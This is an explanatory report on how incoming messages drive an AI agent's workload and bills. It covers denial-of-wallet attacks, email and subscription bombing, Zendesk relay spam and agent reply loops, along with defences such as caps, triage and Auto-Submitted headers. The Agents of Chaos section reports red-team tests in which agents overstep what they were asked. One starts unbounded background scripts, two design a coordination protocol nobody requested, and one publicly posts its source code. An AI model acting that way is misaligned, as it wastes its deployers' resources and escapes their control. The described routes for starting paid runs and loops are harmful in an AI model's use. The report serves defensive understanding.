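# How Incoming Messages Drive an AI Agent's Workload and Spending

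## Agents that strangers can start

A message-triggered agent is an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps of work) that starts automatically whenever a message arrives, such as an email, a support ticket or a line in a chat channel. The deployer, the person or organisation that set up the agent, pays a provider for the language model's work. But the sender decides when that work begins, and the sender can be anyone outside the deployer's organisation who can get a message to the agent.

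Suppose a company sells accounting software and prints the address of its support inbox on every page of its website. When an email arrives, a program passes it to a language model with standing instructions (be polite, never promise refunds). The model cannot look anything up by itself, so the deployer has given it tools, which are ordinary software that can search the customer database, fetch a page of the manual or send a reply. The model outputs a request for the customer's record, and the program runs the search and returns the result. The model then requests a page of the manual and writes an answer, which another tool sends. Each time the program submits text to the model and gets text back, it makes one model call. Everything from the first call to the sent reply is one run. Any email to the inbox starts a run, whether it is a customer's question about a forgotten password, a newsletter,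 an out-of-office notice or nonsense from a stranger.

### What an extra email costs, and whom

Providers commonly charge by the token, a piece of text about a word long or shorter. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, write the cost of an agent's session as a sum over its model calls: the tokens that go in, times the input price, plus the tokens that come out, times the output price. The input grows faster than the number of calls, because each call usually carries the whole history so far, including every earlier tool result. If the opening text has P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens and the run takes N calls, the total input is

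N × P + (N × (N − 1) / 2) × T

With an opening text of 3,000 tokens and tool results of 1,000 tokens each, five calls use a total of 25,000 input tokens and ten calls use 75,000, so doubling the calls triples the input. Microsoft writes in a post on cost control for agents that monitoring single requests doesn't show the whole run, which spans many of them, and that because the bill arrives late, a deployer has to stop overspending while the run is still going.

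Senders don't pay for the runs their emails start. If each run costs the accounting company ten cents, a thousand unwanted emails cost it $100, and the sender needs only a mail account and a short script. Senders can also add to the company's costs without meaning any harm. For example, a worried customer who writes four times about one invoice starts four runs.

### From denial of service to denial of wallet

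Attackers exploited a similar imbalance long before there were agents, though at first they weren't trying to run up the victim's bill. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a machine more traffic than it can handle, so legitimate users cannot get through. In September 1996, such an attack brought down Panix, an early internet provider, for several days. The harm in this kind of attack is mainly the outage, because a company that owns its servers pays about the same whether they are overloaded or idle.

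Cloud customers lost that protection. They rent computing power by use, and the service can add machines automatically as traffic rises, so a flood of traffic that would once have caused an outage may instead produce a larger bill. Christofer Hoff, a security architect at Unisys, called this economic denial of sustainability. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) dates the term to 2008. When Cohen put the idea to an online forum in *Cloud Attack* (2009), several people replied that it was old news. One compared it with spam, and another recalled hackers who took revenge for bad customer support by advertising a company's toll-free sales number as a free sex line. The most useful comparison was with click fraud, in which someone runs up an advertiser's bill with false clicks. The commenter wrote that search companies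 had accepted responsibility for policing click fraud and that advertisers could lose only what they had prepaid, whereas Amazon's cloud customers carried the risk themselves. Hoff answered that he had not claimed the idea was new. He thought Yahoo, Amazon and eBay could defend themselves, but most businesses could not and expected their provider to do it.

A passage from the Rational Survivability blog, which Guillaume Fortaine quoted to Ramasubramanian (2010) on a mailing list for network operators, describes these attacks as "death by a thousand cuts", made up of legitimate requests at volumes that may appear normal. *Abusing Public Third-Party Services for EDoS Attacks* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated that they can also be cheap to mount.

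"Denial of wallet" is a term from serverless computing, in which a developer uploads small functions, the cloud platform runs one when an event calls for it, and the developer pays for the running time. In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) defined the attack as "the intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions", which financially exhausts the victim. An attacker can increase the number of invocations, or the running time or other resources each one uses. On the researchers' test platform, a single machine running an old flooding tool triggered over 130,000 invocations in an hour. In a separate test, a function that shrinks uploaded pictures to thumbnails ran for about 0.24 seconds on an image 540 pixels on a side and 9.9 seconds on one of 8,640 pixels, so the larger upload used about forty times as much paid time.

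Limiting requests from any single source restrained the flood, so Kelly and colleagues gave more attention to what they call leeches, programs that send requests slowly enough to pass for customers and continue for months. They calculated that 1,000 machines, each sending 2,000 requests an hour to a function like the thumbnail one, would cost its owner about $40,000 in a month. That is 1.4 billion requests at roughly three thousandths of a cent each. Agents cost far more per trigger. The most expensive ordinary session in tests by Zhang and colleagues cost 2.5 cents at list prices. At that rate, about 1.6 million runs would cost the same $40,000, with one nine-hundredth of the traffic.

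Kelly and colleagues also noticed a problem with the obvious remedy, timeouts and throttling. These limits protect the owner's money, but an attacker can use up the allowance and shut out real users, which turns the attack back into denial of service.

It is hard to say how often real denial-of-wallet attacks happen. None was on public record in 2021. In 2025, Dorsett and colleagues still found little real-world data, which they attributed to victims not recognising the attacks and companies not disclosing them. Only ten studies met the criteria for their review. The dollar figures in this literature come mostly from simulations and calculations, so they are better evidence that the attacks are possible than that they are common.

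Kelly and colleagues thought the threat was unique to serverless computing. The term has since spread to any attack that makes the victim pay for unwanted computation, whether or not the service stays up. Zhang and colleagues apply it to agents. Their attacker controls a tool that the agent already uses and pads the tool's results, so the deployer pays for the padding again at every later call. A stranger who can only email the agent has less access than this attacker, but the deployer still pays for every run the stranger starts.

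### OWASP's "unbounded consumption"

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its list for applications that use large language models includes denial of wallet as one of seven examples of a broader risk, unbounded consumption. According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, this occurs when an application "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one use of the model to produce output. The consequences include outages, financial loss and theft of the model, whose behaviour an attacker can copy by querying it often enough.

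OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, in which the entry kept its name and rose from tenth place to sixth. The definition, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* paraphrases it, is close to the old one, but the emphasis has moved from denial of service to unequal costs. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, quotes the new text's warning that attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". That fits the support inbox well, although the routes OWASP lists are crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows, and an ordinary email can have the same effect.

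The advice has also changed. The 2025 entry recommended quotas on requests from a single source. The new edition keeps them, but by Invicti's account it no longer treats counting requests as enough, and it also recommends spending caps, circuit breakers that can halt an agent, and controls that take tokens into account. The entry's higher rank, sixth place, largely reflects practitioners' worry, because OWASP gave their vote three quarters of the weight and a collection of 7,714 incidents the rest.

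### The spending identity

Quotas, caps and circuit breakers act at different points, and a little bookkeeping makes it easier to see where. Let n_s be the number of messages that sender s sends in a day, a_s the share of them that the deployer admits to the agent, and c_s the average cost of the runs they start. Daily spending S is then the sum over all senders:

S = Σ_s (n_s × a_s × c_s)

The equation is true by definition and can't be used to predict next week's bill, but any attack has to raise at least one term on the right-hand side, and any defence has to keep at least one of those terms down.

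Suppose the accounting company has 100 customers who each write twice a day. It admits every message and each run costs ten cents, so S is $20. If a stranger's script sends 5,000 emails from one address, it adds $500. A filter that admits only 2% of that mail reduces the addition to $10. The stranger might instead send just 50 emails that each make the agent read the entire manual, at $4 a run, which adds $200. The stranger could also spread the 5,000 emails over 5,000 addresses. Each address then sends fewer emails than a typical customer, and if the filter cannot tell them from customers, the extra cost is $500 again.

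| Event or defence | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Flood from one address | Raises n_s for that sender |
| Flood from many invented addresses | Adds senders to the sum, each with a small n_s |
| Reply loop, in which the agent and another automatic system keep answering each other | Raises n_s for the other system |
| Message that imitates a genuine request to get past a filter | Raises a_s |
| Message that causes a long run | Raises c_s |
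| Triage, a cheap decision before the full agent starts | Lowers a_s, or lowers c_s by choosing simpler handling |
| Rate limit, a maximum number of messages or runs in a period | Bounds n_s × a_s for one sender, or its sum over all senders |
| Limit on the length of a single run | Bounds c_s |
| Per-sender budget, a maximum amount of work or money per sender | Bounds n_s × a_s × c_s for that sender |
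| Spending cap, a maximum total in a period | Bounds S |

The factors are not independent. A poor answer from the agent can prompt a follow-up question, which raises n_s, and each exchange lengthens the thread, which raises c_s. The equation also leaves out the cost of triage. If the company uses a small model to read every email and reject most of them, it still pays for reading the rejected ones, and the total may be large if enough emails arrive.

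### Ceiling and allocation

A deployer can control its spending in two separate senses. It controls the ceiling if it chose the largest value that S can take under any incoming traffic, and it controls allocation if it decides whose messages the spending serves. Control of the ceiling requires that choice because S always has some maximum, since mail servers and model providers can handle only so much, and a maximum the deployer didn't choose may be far above what it can afford.

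A company can limit its total spending without limiting each sender's share, or the reverse. Suppose the accounting company caps its spending at $30 a day and handles messages in order of arrival. If the cap works as intended, no amount of traffic can cost it more than $30 a day. But a stranger's script that starts at midnight can use up the money with 300 emails, and customers who write at nine in the morning get no answer. The stranger has then decided how the company's budget is allocated, which is the return to denial of service that Kelly and colleagues described. Now suppose the company drops the cap and allows each address $1 a day. No address can use another's share, but a stranger can create ten thousand addresses and spend $10,000 a day.

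One respondent in the 2009 forum argued that the whole problem was one of identity. That seems right for allocation, since a deployer cannot divide money fairly among senders it cannot tell apart. But the deployer can cap total spending without knowing who sent each message.

Some runaway bills involve no outsider. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, described how his own coding agent fell into a loop and cost him just under $500 because he had set no limit on automatic top-ups. Someone in the discussion that Cohen opened said that software errors also caused most sudden launches of large numbers of machines on Amazon's cloud. Such costs fall outside S, which counts only runs that senders start. A cap on total spending would have helped Albergotti, but filters and per-sender budgets would not have. If a software error occurs inside a run that a stranger's email started, it raises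 c_s and counts towards S, even if the stranger meant no harm.

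## How an incoming message becomes a run and a charge

A stranger's email passes through several programs before the deployer owes anything for it, and their default settings affect the bill. Three systems have documentation detailed enough to trace an email through most of this process. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no programming. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people run on their own machines and can connect to a Gmail inbox. Zendesk sells help-desk software that files each customer request as a ticket, and its AI agents can answer tickets that arrive by email.

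### From the inbox to the agent

The mail server accepts the email and stores it. Another program then has to detect it. According to OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers*, Gmail sends notice of new mail through Pub/Sub, a Google service that passes messages between programs. Pub/Sub delivers the notice to a small program called the watcher, which forwards the email's contents to OpenClaw's main process, the Gateway. The Gateway then starts the agent.

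In Copilot Studio, the agent's builder picks an event from a library that includes new files, new database rows and the passing of a set amount of time. Zendesk instead checks a ticket against a rule whenever someone creates or updates the ticket. According to Zendesk's *Managing AI agents connected to email channels*, the default rule notifies the AI agent of every public comment on an email ticket, including the one that opens it.

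Some notifications don't lead to a run. Zendesk's rule also fires when the company's own staff reply, so the notification includes the roles of the people involved so that the agent can ignore those replies. By default, the agent also doesn't reply to tickets more than three days old. OpenClaw's watcher skips spam, drafts, deleted mail and sent mail in Gmail. In the spending identity, these defaults lower a_s, the share admitted, before the deployer adds its own filters.

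The default rule also determines how many runs a long exchange causes. According to Zendesk's *Default ticket trigger and automations created for AI agents*, the company's older email agent, which it will withdraw on December 10, 2026, generates a reply only when a customer opens a ticket. Its later follow-ups are fixed texts. The current agent also answers later comments, so a customer who sends five emails about one problem can start five runs instead of getting the one generated reply the older agent would have produced.

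Each notification carries a payload, the text and data the agent will work from. Zendesk's payload contains the ticket's title and latest comment, plus identifiers for the ticket and the person who opened it. OpenClaw's sample setup places the email's sender, subject and body under an instruction to summarise the email as untrusted data and not to follow any links or instructions inside it. Copilot Studio also lets the builder put instructions in the payload, although the default for a changed database row is just "Use content from Body".

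Microsoft also starts billing at the payload. Its *Event trigger overview* defines a billable message as anything sent to the agent that triggers an action or a response, including payloads. This applies whether a person typed a question or a program detected a newsletter.

### Inside the run

The agent program combines the payload with its standing instructions and makes the first model call. In Copilot Studio, the model can choose only from the actions and topics (prepared stretches of conversation) that the builder has defined. In Microsoft's example, an agent starts whenever a company receives an order. It gets product details from a knowledge source and then takes four actions: it confirms that the product is available, checks the shipping times, approves the order and emails the customer.

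The run in OpenClaw's recommended setup is much shorter. The Gateway starts one isolated run per email, and the agent that reads the mail has almost no tools and no access to the deployer's main workspace. It writes a summary and sends nothing back. The Gateway prepares at most 200 runs from each batch of mail, but this does not cap the number of runs per day. It also confirms each run when it accepts it, before the model has finished, so the confirmations show a deployer how many emails the agent admitted but not what they cost.

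Zendesk emails an agent's reply to the customer and adds it to the ticket as a public comment. A new public comment triggers the default rule, so Zendesk also notifies the agent of its own reply.

Usage is measured last, sometimes long after the run. Microsoft totals credit use daily, and some of the data may arrive late, according to its *FAQ for Copilot Studio billing and licensing*. OpenClaw runs use the deployer's own account with a model provider, so charges build up there, usually by the token. Zendesk waits three days before deciding whether a conversation is billable.

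### The price of a run

Microsoft charges for Copilot Studio in Copilot Credits. A prewritten answer costs 1 credit, a model-generated answer costs 2, and an agent action costs 5. A search of the organisation's own files and messages adds 10. Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance* gives a pay-as-you-go price of $0.01 a credit, which customers pay after the end of the month. Microsoft counts the order-processing run as four actions of 5 credits each, so the run costs 20 credits, or $0.20.

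That figure is probably low. Microsoft counts triggers as agent actions, and it charges for a knowledge source lookup on top of the action itself, but its total for the order-processing agent leaves out both. Agents on the newer GitHub Copilot harness, a different engine for running them, also use more credits as the work gets more complex. However, a customer who prepays can get 25,000 credits for $200 a month at Microsoft's list price, which lowers the cost of the run to $0.16. Twenty cents per run is a reasonable round figure.

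A hypothetical retailer's support inbox receives 400 genuine messages a day. At $0.20 a run, the agent costs $80 a day. One day 20,000 junk messages also arrive, and the retailer admits them all. The junk adds 20,000 × $0.20, or $4,000, bringing the day's cost to $4,080, 51 times the usual amount. A prepaid pack of 25,000 credits would normally last the retailer about three days. If the junk arrived evenly through the day, the pack would run out in about an hour and a half. What happened next would depend on the platform's rules for customers who run out of credits.

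The example assumes that a junk message makes the agent do as much work as a real one. If the agent recognised a newsletter and stopped, it might use only the 5 credits for the trigger. At that rate, the 20,000 messages would add $1,000, still more than twelve times the cost of a normal day.

Microsoft doesn't charge for many uses of these agents by employees with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. This exemption wouldn't help the retailer because, according to Microsoft's training material, agents that run without a licensed user's request consume credits.

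### Who pays for junk

Under per-token and per-action pricing, the deployer pays for every message it accepts, whether or not the run helps anyone. In a related case described in Microsoft's FAQ, an agent's greeting uses a credit even if the visitor never replies, because billing is based on what the agent does.

Some vendors charge for results instead. Zendesk has sorted conversations into three tiers since May 2026. If a person has to finish the job, the conversation is an assisted escalation. If the customer asks for nothing further within 72 hours of the agent's answer, a language model assesses whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If so, the conversation is a verified resolution, and if not, it is a contained resolution. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026), so a newsletter that gets no real answer should cost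 nothing.

Zendesk already had a similar rule for email, though TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* presented this pricing as a first. Under the earlier terms, Zendesk charged for an email conversation only if the agent had replied and the exchange had passed a language model's check. Zendesk tells customers to ask its sales staff for the new tiers' prices, so outsiders can't calculate what a resolution costs.

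Intercom, a competitor, does publish its price. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, it charges $0.99 when its agent, Fin, resolves a conversation, and at most once per conversation. It charges nothing if Fin identifies the conversation as spam or if the sender never answers a clarifying question. But if Fin gives an answer and the customer leaves without asking for more, Intercom assumes that Fin resolved the problem and charges the $0.99, even if the customer left in frustration. When a company uses Fin with another vendor's help desk, Fin waits 24 hours for a reply before the conversation counts as resolved. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the conversation for more help.

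This rule works for customers who stop writing because they have what they need. But a script that sends thousands of fake questions doesn't write back either, so each question that Fin answers looks resolved. Zendesk's extra check may not catch these conversations. If the agent correctly answers a fake question about the returns policy, a language model that reads only the text is unlikely to mark the request as unresolved.

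The retailer's costs for the day depend heavily on the share of junk messages that get an answer. The example assumes that each message is a separate conversation and that the agent resolves 60% of the genuine ones. The $0.20 and $0.99 figures come from different products, so the pattern matters more than the exact totals.

| Pricing and treatment of junk | Genuine messages | Junk | Day's total |
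|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 a run, all junk admitted | $80.00 | $4,000.00 | $4,080.00 |
| $0.99 a resolution, no junk answered | $237.60 | $0.00 | $237.60 |
| $0.99 a resolution, 10% of junk answered | $237.60 | $1,980.00 | $2,217.60 |
| $0.99 a resolution, all junk answered | $237.60 | $19,800.00 | $20,037.60 |

On a normal day, paying per resolution costs the retailer about three times as much as paying per run. In return, the retailer avoids charges for junk messages, but only those that the vendor's agent declines to answer. Once the agent answers more than about 19% of the 20,000 messages, paying per resolution costs more than paying per run.

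The vendor's invoice also omits the cost of the retailer's staff time. Neither company charges for an ordinary escalation, so an email that asks to speak to a person may add nothing to the bill, but an employee still has to open it. If the agent passed on 5% of the junk and each message took a minute to dismiss, staff would spend nearly 17 hours on it, which would cost $500 at $30 an hour. Intercom does charge $0.99 for a handoff if the deployer has written a procedure that ends in one, so a stranger who triggers such a procedure costs the retailer both the fee and the staff time.

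The vendor still has to pay to run the model when the deployer pays nothing for a junk conversation. TechRadar noted that Zendesk could incur costs it can't recover from its clients. This resembles the click-fraud arrangement from the 2009 forum discussion. Paying for the processing gives the vendor a reason to stop junk before it reaches a model, but that incentive is weaker for junk that its agent answers, since those conversations may bring in money. The vendor also decides which conversations count as resolved.

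### What the deployer can change

A deployer can have the agent process messages in batches instead of starting one run per message. Copilot Studio can start an agent on a schedule, for example every ten minutes, and an agent with a suitable tool could then deal with all the mail that has arrived since the last run. That makes 144 runs a day, no matter how many emails come in. At 5 credits per trigger, the schedule alone costs $7.20 a day, even if the inbox is empty. Batching stops strangers from controlling how often the agent runs, but they still affect how much it reads each time.

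Whether batching saves money depends on the work. If the standing instructions take 3,000 tokens and each email takes 500, an agent that only summarises emails, as OpenClaw's reader does, takes in 70,000 tokens when it handles twenty emails in separate runs but 13,000 in a single batch, because it reads the instructions once. These figures exclude the model's output and any discount for repeated text.

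Suppose each email also needs one customer record of 1,000 tokens. Twenty separate runs use 160,000 input tokens. A batched agent that fetches the records one at a time makes 21 model calls, and each call includes all twenty emails and every record fetched so far. The earlier formula for input tokens gives a total of 483,000, about three times as many as the separate runs. If the agent can request all twenty records at once, it needs only two calls and 46,000 tokens.

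Batching also makes customers wait longer for an answer, and it puts a stranger's email in the same text as theirs, so instructions hidden in that email might change how the agent handles the customers' requests. OpenClaw's setup avoids this by giving each email its own run and closed-off environment.

A deployer can also fix routine steps in advance instead of having the model choose them. In Copilot Studio, a fixed sequence of steps is called an agent flow. Its actions cost 13 credits per hundred, while each action the agent chooses costs 5. If the four steps of the order-processing run are always the same, the builder could put them in one flow that the agent calls as a single action. At Microsoft's rates, the run would then cost about 5.5 credits instead of 20, and the retailer's day with the junk would cost about $1,130 instead of $4,080. This works only when every message needs the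 same steps, which is more often true of orders than of complaints.

How much a deployer saves by switching to a cheaper model depends on how it is billed. A deployer who pays by the token saves in proportion to the drop in price. Copilot Studio charges the same rate for an agent action whichever model the agent uses, so the retailer would still pay 20 credits. It would save only where it had been using a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Microsoft's surcharge for such a model raises the price of a generated answer from 2 credits to about 12. A customer who pays per resolution saves nothing, because the vendor pays for the model.

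OpenClaw lets the deployer choose a separate model for Gmail, and a cheaper one could save money. However, its documentation recommends the latest and best model available from the provider for any inbox that receives untrusted mail, and the sample configuration sets the model to a high level of reasoning. OpenClaw doesn't give a reason there, but stronger models are generally harder to mislead with instructions hidden in an email. A deployer could make a weaker model safer by giving it as few tools as OpenClaw's reader has. It could then sort and summarise the retailer's mail, but it couldn't look up an order or send a reply.

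## Floods, fake tickets and reply loops

The simplest way to raise an agent's bill is to send it more messages, and each resulting run can be ordinary. In the spending identity, either n_s rises for one sender or new senders join the sum. Most evidence about floods comes from attacks on mailboxes that people read, so applying it to agents takes some inference.

### How an inbox fills up

An email bomb is a deliberate flood of email to one address. In the crudest version, a script sends thousands of copies of the same message, and spam filters catch many of them because the copies look alike.

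In subscription bombing, an attacker enters the victim's address into newsletter and registration forms on many unrelated websites, and each site sends the victim a confirmation or a newsletter. In *Week 6*, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that these emails come from legitimate companies with correctly configured servers, so they pass the standard checks on whether a domain authorised its mail. Blacklists and spam filters therefore usually fail to stop them. The NCSC adds that aggressive filtering could also block legitimate notifications.

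In *Subscription Bombing*, Payer and Wüest (2026) analysed 24 real campaigns with 46,970 unwanted emails, an average of nearly 2,000 per campaign. The security company Fortra put the typical peak higher, at 10,000 messages per campaign, or around 1,000 a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mail Bombing Attacks Fuel IT Helpdesk Impersonation Scams*. Alger (2025) described an attack in which one person received more than 150 emails from 107 domains in under five minutes. Each domain sent fewer than two emails on average, so a per-domain limit would have stopped almost none of them.

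The attackers usually want to bury a security alert from a bank or shop, or to phone the victim while posing as IT staff who can stop the flood. If an agent reads the mailbox, its deployer pays for the extra runs, whether or not the attackers know about the agent. At the retailer's $0.20 a run, an average campaign in Payer and Wüest's collection would cost about $390, and one at Fortra's peak would cost $2,000. Newsletters keep coming after the attacker has stopped. If 500 of the lists send one email a week, they add $100 a week until someone unsubscribes.

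Fortra saw signs that the attackers use an AI agent to find and fill in the signup forms. If so, they pay for model calls too, so the costs are less lopsided than with a simple script. But after the attacker pays for a signup, the victim's deployer pays for every newsletter that follows.

Honest customers can cause a surge just as large. Suppose the retailer's payment page fails, 3,000 customers write to ask about it, and 1,000 of them write again an hour later. The 4,000 messages cost $800, ten times the retailer's normal daily bill. A good spam filter would admit them all because they come from customers with a real problem. The retailer would do better to put a notice on its website than to have an agent investigate the same failure 4,000 times.

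A single email can start several runs. Nylas, which sells software for connecting programs to mailboxes, notifies the deployer's program of each new email at least once. If the program doesn't confirm receipt quickly enough, Nylas sends the notification again, making up to five attempts in total. A program that waits for the agent to finish before confirming could therefore start a second run on an email the agent is already answering. Nylas advises developers to confirm immediately, record each email's identifier and skip any email whose identifier is already recorded. It also recommends locking the thread so that two copies of the program can't answer the same email at the same time.

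### The Zendesk campaigns

Attackers also used support forms to make companies send the mail. Companies that use Zendesk can let anyone open a ticket without proving who they are. The attacker enters the victim's email address as the requester's and writes a subject line. If the company has switched on automatic confirmations, Zendesk immediately emails the victim from the company's domain, often with the attacker's subject line. The attack works even though the attacker can't see the ticket.

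In October 2025, someone used this method against the journalist Brian Krebs. His site, KrebsOnSecurity (2025), reported that thousands of confirmations arrived within a few hours. Hundreds of companies, including Discord, NordVPN and The Washington Post, appeared to be writing to him at once. Some subject lines warned of a police investigation and others insulted him.

Zendesk told KrebsOnSecurity that it had rate limits against large numbers of requests, but they didn't prevent the flood. A spokeswoman said the attackers had used Zendesk's systems in a "distributed, many-against-one manner". The limits may have failed partly because they counted tickets separately for each company. If 300 companies each receive ten fake tickets and send a confirmation for each one, the victim gets 3,000 emails, but ten tickets are too few to trigger any one company's limit.

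Zendesk warned its customers about the method in December, according to Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026). Zendesk calls it relay spam and maintains that it is a side effect of a setting many customers choose, not a vulnerability. It recommends removing certain placeholders, which insert ticket details, from the first automatic reply. That would keep the attacker's words out of the email, but the victim would still receive a confirmation for every fake ticket. Zendesk also recommends accepting tickets only from users the company has already added. This would stop the abuse but also turn away prospective customers with questions.

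A broader campaign followed in January 2026. Some people received more than 1,000 emails, with subject lines that offered free Discord subscriptions or made legal demands. Malwarebytes found no reports of phishing links or scam phone numbers in the emails and could not explain what the attackers wanted. TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign* reported that the abused accounts included those of Discord, Tinder, Riot Games and Dropbox, and that Zendesk responded with new monitoring and limits.

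The emails soon returned. According to TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users*, the attackers had gone through huge lists of email addresses to create fake tickets. Some observers thought Zendesk itself was the target, since servers busy sending fake confirmations may fail to send real ones.

### An agent at either end

These reports describe spam and don't mention AI bills, so the costs to an agent's deployer are inferred from how the systems work. Every fake ticket involves a help desk and an inbox, and an agent could be handling messages at either one.

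A fake help desk ticket could start a run just as a real one does. Zendesk's default rule notifies the agent about email tickets, so tickets from a web form would reach it only if the company had also connected the form. The company would then pay for the run, and the victim would get two emails for each form submission, the confirmation and the agent's answer. In the example with 300 companies, each would pay only $2 for its ten runs, and probably none would notice. But if the attackers in a campaign like the one in January entered 20,000 different victims' addresses into one company's form, the runs would cost that company $4,000.

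Paying per resolution might not help, since the vendor may count the ticket as resolved if the victim ignores the agent's answer. A victim who replies to complain adds to the company's work and, under per-run pricing, starts another paid run.

An agent that watches the flooded inbox could start a run for every confirmation. At $0.20 per run, 3,000 confirmations would cost $600. OpenClaw's Gmail watcher skips the spam folder, but TechRadar noted that these emails pass most spam filters because a legitimate Zendesk system sends them.

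An attacker could also submit the help desk's form with the address of an inbox that another company's agent answers. The confirmation email starts that agent, and its reply appears on the ticket as a new comment, which starts the help desk's agent. That single submission sets off a conversation between the two companies' agents, and the attacker doesn't have to send anything else.

### Why two agents keep answering each other

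*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard written long before AI agents, describes how two people's automatic responders can keep answering each other's mail. Moore lists these loops among the possible attacks because someone can set one up deliberately, but they also happen by accident.

Suppose one of the accounting company's customers has its own agent for supplier mail, and this agent asks for a copy of an invoice. The accounting company's support agent sends the invoice and offers further help. That email starts a run of the customer's agent, which replies with thanks, and the reply starts another run of the support agent, which answers "you're welcome." The customer had what it needed once the invoice arrived, but every incoming message starts a run, even when no work is left.

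Each reply in a reply loop looks reasonable on its own, because the support agent has instructions to be polite and answer customers, and the latest email comes from a customer. A simple filter could detect a holiday responder that sends the same text every time, but two agents may word every reply differently. Neither program counts the replies unless the deployers have added a limit.

The cost of each run also rises as the thread gets longer. Suppose the support agent makes one model call per run, its standing instructions take 3,000 tokens, each email takes 200, and the program includes the whole thread every time. After K replies, the support agent has taken in a total of

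3,000 × K + 200 × K²

tokens. If each side takes a minute to answer, the support agent sends 720 replies a day. It takes in about 106 million tokens on the first day and 313 million on the second. At $2 per million tokens, that costs $212 and then $626. If the program included only the latest email, the cost would be less than $5 a day. In practice the thread might outgrow the amount of text the model can read, since by the end of the first day a single run takes in about 291,000 tokens. The customer pays for a similar series of runs on its side.

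In a worse version, one message causes several replies, each of which triggers several more. Moore calls this "sorcerer's apprentice" mode. For example, a help desk might treat every reply as a new ticket and send both a confirmation and an agent's answer. If the other company's agent replied to both, the number of messages would double each round, and ten rounds would turn one message into 1,024.

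### Loops and floods in *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and their own virtual machines, then invited twenty researchers to try to misuse or break them over two weeks. In the tests involving wasted resources, the people instructing the agents had no authority over them.

The work on loops began when an owner panicked and took down one of two agents that seemed to be answering each other endlessly. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to write more. The researchers then tried four times to create a real loop, all on Discord.

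In the first case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes. In the second, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. Such scripts use the machine's computing power but don't necessarily call the model, so they may add little to a token bill.

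In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. After about six minutes, it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

The fourth attempt produced the longest exchange. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents went on to design a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had asked for. Shapira and colleagues report that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The web version of *Agents of Chaos* instead reports that it lasted about an hour on February 8, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that had kept it going. The shorter duration seems more likely to be right, because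 the web version gives a date and links to the logs.

At $10 per million tokens, the loop's 60,000 tokens would cost only 60 cents. The experiment shows that an outsider can start a loop with a few instructions. It doesn't show that two support agents would fall into one just by exchanging polite replies, because the researcher had to tell both agents to keep responding. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. If each check called the model, the job would cost money even when no messages came.

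In a separate test, a researcher sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and after the tenth the owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped working. This was a conventional denial of service, and it could have lowered the model bill, because the server could no longer deliver messages that start runs. The same researcher had asked two agents to remember all their conversations, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. The team measured how much storage this used but did not measure the tokens. If an agent reads such a file whenever that person writes, each new message costs more than the one before, so the person's messages raise c_s as well as n_s.

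These tests are the closest thing to a documented case, as there appears to be no confirmed public example of an outsider running up a real deployer's AI bill through the number of messages alone. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because victims may not recognise such an attack, as with similar attacks on serverless computing. A support team could easily attribute a high bill to a busy month.

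### Stopping a loop

Moore's main remedy is a label in the email's header, the technical information that mail programs mostly hide. An automatic reply should include the field "Auto-Submitted" with the value "auto-replied", and automatic responders should not answer a message in which this field has any value other than "no". If the support agent's program labels its replies and the customer's program checks for the label, the loop ends with the support agent's first reply, even if the customer's program doesn't label its own mail.

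A support agent that follows this rule strictly will ignore some real customers. A customer may have an AI assistant write to the accounting company, and if the assistant labels the email honestly, the support agent won't answer it. That gives the assistant's developer a reason to leave the label off. Instead of ignoring labelled emails, the company could let them start a run but allow fewer replies to them.

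Automatic mail is also hard to detect when senders don't follow the standard. Martin (2015), a developer who wrote a detector and scanned about 100,000 emails with it, found that reliable detection "is not always easy".

Moore also recommends that an out-of-office responder wait several days, seven by default, before sending the same notice to the same person again. If the support agent answers such a notice, it wastes a run, but the exchange ends there because no second notice follows. The support agent can't adopt the same limit, because a customer may need several answers in one afternoon.

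Another of Moore's safeguards is an empty return address. Mail servers report delivery failures to the return address, which is separate from the address a person replies to. Automatic responders must not answer a message whose return address is empty. However, an AI agent that uses an ordinary mail tool may bypass this safeguard by replying to the visible address, as a person would. Moore didn't consider chat services, so none of these rules covered the exchange between Ash and Flux.

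A deployer can take other precautions without the other side's cooperation. The first is to make the agent's program ignore the agent's own messages. Nylas sends the same kind of notification for outgoing and incoming email, so a program that doesn't check the sender could start a run on the agent's own reply. Nylas recommends checking the sender's address before doing anything else. A similar check of Discord user IDs could have kept Flux from answering itself.

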